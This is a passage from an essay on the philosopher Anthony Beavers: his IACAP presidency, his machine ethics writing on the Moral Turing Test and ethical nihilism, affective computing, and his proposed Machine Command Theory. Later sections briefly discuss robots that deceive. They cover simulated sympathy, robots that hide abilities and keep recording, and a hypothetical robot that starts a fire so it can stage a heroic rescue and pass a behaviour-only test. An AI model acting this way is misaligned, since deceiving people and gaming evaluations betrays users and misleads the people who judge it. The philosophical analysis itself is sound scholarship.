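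With Jones, Beavers edited an issue of the journal *Minds and Machines* in which eight papers raised objections to Floridi's book and Floridi replied. The editors finished it in September 2013, and it appeared in 2014. Five of the papers dealt with Floridi's theory of knowledge and three with his metaphysics. In one, the computer scientist Jan van Leeuwen argued that the method of levels of abstraction may need annotations, which are notes from outside a level on how to look at it. Jones and Beavers also edited a 2015 issue of the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* on Floridi and artificial intelligence. Floridi had visited Evansville for three days in November 2012, when he gave three lectures, one of them on Steve Jobs's philosophy of design, and a three-hour seminar for honors students.

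### IACAP, from teaching software to a single conference

By then Beavers had succeeded Floridi as president of the International Association for Computing and Philosophy. The association grew out of attempts to teach philosophy, especially logic, with computers. According to the association's *History*, philosophers held sessions on the subject at a teaching conference in Toledo in 1984 and compared logic programs at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association in 1985. In March 1986 developers of teaching software held the first conference devoted to philosophy and computers, a two-day workshop at Cleveland State University.

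Yearly conferences followed, and they covered a wider range of subjects as philosophers began to use computers in research as well as in class. A separate series for the western United States opened in Oregon in January 2001. The organizers then set up an international association, whose constitution dates from 2004.

Some accounts call Beavers IACAP's fourth president. On the association's list of past presidents, he comes after Robert Cavalier, Jon Dorbolo (2003–2006) and Floridi (2006–2011). Cavalier, who ran the early conferences, is listed as "founder" with no dates, and Beavers is the third president if Cavalier is not counted.

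The main change of his presidency was replacing the association's regional conferences with one yearly meeting, which at first alternated between North America and Europe. The decision came after the 2010 North American conference, while Floridi was handing over to Beavers, so both probably had a part in it. The first joint meeting took place at Aarhus University in Denmark on July 4–6, 2011. Charles Ess organized it and Ruth Hagengruber chaired the program (IACAP, 2011). Beavers sat on the program committee and gave the presidential address, on whether ethics is computable.

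The meeting marked 25 years since the Cleveland workshop. None of its ten tracks was about teaching, and several dealt with robots, surveillance or digital warfare. Holding a single meeting brought together people who might otherwise have attended different ones, but some of them had to cross an ocean to attend. For the first time, the association helped younger scholars with the cost. The call for papers, Logic List's *IACAP 2011*, offered up to six $500 bursaries to doctoral students and postdocs, each of which would have paid for only part of a transatlantic trip.

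In 2012, the centenary of Alan Turing's birth, IACAP merged its meeting with that of AISB, the British society for artificial intelligence. The joint congress ran from July 2 to 6 at the University of Birmingham, with Beavers and the computer scientist John Barnden as program co-chairs. Apart from six plenary talks, every paper belonged to a themed symposium. In their foreword to the volume containing Ruffo's *The robot, a stranger to ethics* (2012), the chairs say they wanted to encourage new collaboration within and between fields. That volume comes from a symposium on the moral standing of machines. The program included David Gunkel's "A Vindication of the Rights of Machines" and a paper by Joanna Bryson, his opponent in that debate and one of his co-editors.

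Beavers edited the proceedings of another symposium, on computational philosophy. Its papers, listed in jgrey4296's *2012 aisb computational philosophy.bib*, include one on whether machines can have intentions by Don Berkich, who later became president of IACAP. "Bill Gates Is Not a Parking Meter", by Catherine Legg and Samuel Sarjant, is about using philosophy to catch errors when software automatically sorts things into categories.

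The 2013 meeting, held at the University of Maryland on July 15–17, was themed "Minds, Machines and Morals". ISPR's *Call* (2012) asked for work on machines as moral agents and patients in a future of self-driving cars and robotic surgery. Mariarosaria Taddeo became president in 2013. Jones joined the board that September to handle membership and promotion, so Evansville kept a connection with the association's leadership.

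In April 2016 the National Science Foundation appointed Beavers to a review panel for its National Robotics Initiative, his first time advising the agency. The panel was due to meet in Arlington, Virginia, on May 23 to evaluate proposals on the social, behavioral and economic aspects of robots that work alongside people. He had already reviewed proposals three times for the National Endowment for the Humanities, which had funded his work on Noesis.

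## Moral machines: from a threat to ethics to a possible necessity

Beavers came to machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that act on moral considerations, as a sympathetic reviewer. His 2009 review of *Moral Machines*, a book by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, begins with a toaster that catches fire and burns down a house. Nobody would call the toaster immoral, but Beavers expected people to start blaming machines that decide their own course of action before philosophers had settled whether those machines deserved it. Computers were already regulating the American power grid and monitoring financial transactions. Wallach and Allen predicted that within a few years a computer system would cause a catastrophe by making a decision without human oversight. Beavers wrote that the book explained why machine morality was "already necessary".

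Wallach and Allen considered two ways of building a moral machine. An engineer could start from an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, and work out what a computer would need to apply it. Or the engineer could let a machine learn from experience, as a child does. They doubted that either would succeed alone and recommended combining them, with virtue ethics as the model. They did not expect machines to have consciousness or free will any time soon, but they thought that only "functional equivalence of behavior" mattered for practical design, so the machine had to act as a moral person would. Beavers quoted this without objecting. Three years later he published a chapter about where this view could lead.

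### How "moral" could go the way of "thinking"

Beavers's chapter *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism* appeared in *Robot ethics* (2012), edited by Lin, Abney and Bekey. Beavers begins with Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed to judge a machine's intelligence by whether its conversation could pass for a person's. Turing predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". The inventor Ray Kurzweil suggested in 1990 that Turing had been right, although no machine had yet passed the test. Researchers had come to treat thinking as a kind of computation, which computers could do in principle and people did in practice.

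Beavers finds it hard to say when the meaning of "thinking" began to change, but he sees signs of the change in early modern philosophy and perhaps even among the Greeks. He is more concerned that the word has lost its connection to thoughtfulness, insight and wisdom, which have little place in the computational account. He gives the example of his phone, which he considered smart but not wise.

The Moral Turing Test, which Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser discussed in 2000, could do the same to "moral". In its simplest form, a judge questions a person and a machine about morality and tries to tell which is which. Since a machine might act well but argue badly, the three philosophers also considered giving the judge descriptions of what each had done, without identifying details. But people often behave badly, so the judge could recognize the machine by its better behavior, and it might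 be better to ask which of the two is less moral.

In every version of the test, the judge sees only words or deeds. A machine could therefore pass without having a conscience, intending anything or feeling responsible to anyone, and by the test's standard it would be as moral as the person it competed with. This inner side of moral life, which Beavers calls interiority, would then look unnecessary. A robot that helped every pedestrian who fell in the street would pass without feeling any of the pull that Beavers had described in his lecture on Levinas.

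In *Autonomous Reboot*, Jeffrey White writes that the argument ends with conscience, duty and free will dropping out of ethics, leaving only an agent's place in a chain of causes and effects. Beavers calls this ethical nihilism. Philosophers usually use "nihilism" for the view that nothing is right or wrong. In this scenario, though, people could still sort acts into right and wrong, and machines might do it very well, but the older idea of what it takes to be responsible for an act would disappear.

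White also describes how failure could lead to nihilism. Beavers's "hard problem" for machine ethics is to work out an adequate moral theory. If nobody can make ethics explicit enough to build into a machine, White argues, philosophers may stop trying and eventually forget why it was important. Beavers wanted to reform ethics without asking engineers to stop, and suggested rearranging the traditional moral concepts until solutions to the engineering problems emerged.

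In *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011), Allen thought that machines able to follow moral principles, let alone understand them, were still a long way off. But if Kurzweil was right, people began to describe machines as "thinking" before any had passed Turing's test, and the meaning of "moral" could also change before such machines exist.

### Does a new use of the word change morality?

Whales did not change when biologists stopped classifying them as fish. If morality is likewise independent of what we call moral, engineers who call a robot moral are either mistaken or using the word in a new sense.

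Beavers could say that his phone was smart but not wise because "wise" still had its old meaning. One scientific account of thinking had dropped wisdom, but people still had a word for it. His example suggests that "moral" could also split into two senses, and to some extent it already has. The computer ethicist James Moor distinguishes machines whose behavior merely conforms to moral standards from machines that apply explicit moral procedures, and both from full moral agents such as human beings, a distinction Beavers had explained in his review. Wallach and Allen's remark about behavior also applied only to practical questions of design, and it becomes a claim about morality itself only if someone drops that restriction.

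In *Can machines be people*, another chapter of the same collection, the philosopher Robert Sparrow asks what it would involve to assert seriously, in everyday situations, that a machine has moral standing. The same test works for the term "moral machine", and by that standard the new usage has not spread far. A hospital might advertise its triage software as ethical, but hardly anyone would expect the software to feel remorse about a patient it had turned away.

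The comparison with whales fails in one respect, because whales are what they are whatever people think of them, while holding someone responsible is a human practice that relies on ideas like intention and conscience. A court that stopped asking about intent would be doing something different from what courts do now, whatever the true nature of guilt may be. Beavers's argument is therefore strongest as a prediction that institutions will come to ask of people only what they can ask of machines.

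White thinks this may already have happened, at least in war. Commanders define the mission for soldiers and robots alike, and they treat a refusal by either as a malfunction or worse. This is the best evidence for Beavers that any of his critics has offered, but White weakens it in a note. He says soldiers never fully give up their conscience, and many suffer after their missions. If so, their inner moral life continued even where the institution had no use for it, which the nihilism argument would not lead us to expect.

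White's own answer is to give machines the interior they lack by building artificial agents that are autonomous in Kant's sense, meaning that they impose the moral law on themselves. Ryan Tonkens had argued that Kant's principles forbid this, because the builders would be using the machine merely as a means to human ends and because a machine that reasoned as a Kantian would have to regard its own existence as abhorrent. White replies, drawing on a 1974 argument by Laszlo Versenyi, that Kant's moral law applies to moral agents whatever kind of body they have. People who can create more such agents may even have a duty to do so.

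That would keep conscience in ethics, but it doesn't solve the problem with the test. White himself imagines a robot that sets a house on fire so it can rescue the cat and look like a hero. A judge who saw only the rescue would pass the robot.

### An award, and machines that simulate emotion

In October 2012, three months after the Birmingham congress, Beavers received the World Technology Award in Ethics in New York. He was one of five finalists, and the winners are chosen by their peers. According to the University of Evansville, the award recognized his attempt to show why existing ethical frameworks do not suit the information age and why ethicists need to develop others. This description fits his call to rearrange ethics better than it fits his warning. He then received invitations to speak on the ethics of technology from Athens, Geneva and Xi'an. The Geneva invitation was for a conference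 on affective computing, the design of machines that recognize or simulate emotions.

Beavers finished a chapter on the same subject in February 2016 with Justin Slattery, an Evansville senior majoring in philosophy, creative writing and English. They argue that people can interact fully with machines only on human terms, so machines have to assess how people feel and respond in kind. But a machine that responds with concern is not concerned, and Beavers and Slattery call this "a fundamental deception" that people will find hard to keep in mind. People may grow attached to machines that do not merit it. They still conclude that machines need simulated emotions, partly to make moral decisions and partly because the meaning of an ambiguous remark depends on emotion.

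The phrase "That's just great" is ambiguous because it can express pleasure at good news or annoyance at a spilled drink, and the tone of voice usually shows which. A robot's "step back" will also work better if it sounds alarmed. But to understand the remark about the drink, a machine only has to *recognize* emotion. The claim that it must simulate emotion to decide well needs a further argument, perhaps that emotions determine what an agent attends to first. Beavers had insisted since his dissertation that feelings matter in ethics, so the claim understandably appealed to him. It is harder to reconcile with his fear of nihilism, because simulated feelings help a machine appear moral without giving it an inner life.

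Beavers and Slattery argue that not all deception is bad. In *Robotic Betrayal* (2019), John Danaher also thinks some deception by robots is acceptable. He distinguishes between robots that mislead people about the world, robots that seem to have a feeling or ability they lack, and robots that hide one they have. He worries most about the last kind, which he compares to betrayal. On this view, a care robot that fakes sympathy is less serious than a robot that turns its head away and keeps recording.

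Beavers and Slattery accept that simulated emotion could lead to abuse, and they ask for the standard ethical limits on any new technology. That seems too weak for the problem they describe. Many of those limits, such as informed consent, work by telling people the truth, but if people find it hard to keep in mind that the emotion is simulated, telling them once will not protect them for long.

### Machine Command Theory

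On November 19, 2021, during his fellowship in Pittsburgh, Beavers gave an online talk called *Concerning a Machine Command Theory of Ethics*. In the abstract, he considers whether an artificial intelligence might "outperform conventional moral theories in determining and promulgating moral rules". He calls such research urgent, practical and possibly a moral obligation. He also writes that he had at first worried about the harm moral machines might do to conventional ethics, but now thought that they "might prove morally necessary".

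The change in Beavers's view is smaller than it sounds, because a machine could damage conventional ethics and still be necessary. This is especially so if conventional ethics was already badly suited to its job, as he had been arguing for a decade. He had also called machine morality necessary in 2009, but he meant then that machines making decisions on their own needed moral limits. In 2021 he was asking whether a machine should work out the rules.

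The fellowship profile from the Center for Philosophy of Science describes Beavers's theory as "partly analogous" to divine command theory, which holds that an act is obligatory because God commands it and wrong because God forbids it. Selmer Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor had already applied divine command theory to robots in *Robot ethics*, but their robot was supposed to obey the commands, whereas the machine in Beavers's version issues them.

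Divine command theory faces an old difficulty from Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. Beavers does not mention this difficulty in his abstract, but it seems to apply to the analogy too. Suppose that a machine orders hospitals to treat the youngest patients first. If the order alone makes this right, an order to treat the richest first would have made that right. If the machine gave the order because the rule was already right, it only reported a moral fact that doesn't depend on the order. Some believers, such as the philosopher Robert Adams, reply that the commands that bind us are those of a *loving* God, who would not command cruelty. The builders of a machine can't assume that it is good, because they would have to show it.

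Beavers's phrase "determining and promulgating" fits either reading, because to determine a rule can mean to discover it or to settle it. "Outperform" suggests discovery, since one can only do better at a task that has some standard of success, but it is unclear what the standard would be. A chess program can be judged by whether it wins, but people can check a moral machine only against their own considered judgments. If its answers match those judgments, they learn little, and if its answers differ, they have to decide whether the machine or their own judgment is mistaken. Training the machine to match majority opinion would not help, because in a slaveholding society that training would have produced a machine that classed slavery as acceptable.

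The theory looks more promising for rules that somebody has to settle one way or another. When two automated cars reach a narrow bridge, both need to follow the same rule about which one yields, though it hardly matters what the rule is. A machine that could track thousands of such encounters might choose better rules than any legislature, and its announcement would itself give people a reason to follow them. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz defended a similar account of authority in general, on which a command binds people if obeying it helps them do what they already had reason to do. This would answer Socrates for a limited class of rules, but it would not help much with the questions on which moral theories disagree, such as whether one may kill one person to save five.

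Recent tests of language models as moral advisers have had mixed results. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that Americans rated moral advice from GPT-4o slightly more correct and trustworthy than advice from the ethics columnist of the *New York Times*. The study measured how good the advice seemed to readers. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) found that models favored doing nothing more strongly than people did. Most of the models also leaned toward answering "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reworded the question. Today's models are far more capable than the ones in these studies, but a source of moral commands would need to be free of the bias toward "no" in particular. The theoretical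 problem also remains open. In the doctoral thesis *How to build nice robots*, Jakob Stenseke (2025) proposes a design based on virtue ethics, much as Wallach and Allen had recommended, and discusses the difficulties of using moral theories to design machines at all.

Other philosophers disagree about whether machines should have any moral role. Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, argue that robots are entering such rich social settings that they will need moral skills, and that there are strong reasons to keep developing them responsibly. This only partly supports Beavers, because a care robot can have moral skills without making rules for anyone else. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, thinks the whole project misunderstands ethics. He argues that a moral dilemma is a problem for the particular person who faces it, and that the force of a moral claim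 depends partly on the life of whoever makes it. People listen differently to a pacifist who went to prison for refusing to fight. A machine has no such life to give its commands force. This hardly matters at the narrow bridge, but it matters a good deal if the machine tells someone whether to forgive a parent.

Machine Command Theory could also bring back Beavers's earlier worry, this time about people. White complains that a robot under a built-in "moral governor" is not a moral agent, because its rules come from outside. Someone who did whatever a machine commanded would be in much the same position, and might gradually stop consulting their own conscience. This need not happen, since many religious believers accept God's commands and still examine their motives and feel guilt. But they usually think that God cares about their motives. A machine that checked only whether people complied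 would give them no such reason to examine their motives.

Beavers does not seem to have published the theory since the talk, and there is no sign of a public recording. His later study of college philosophy programs is on a different subject.
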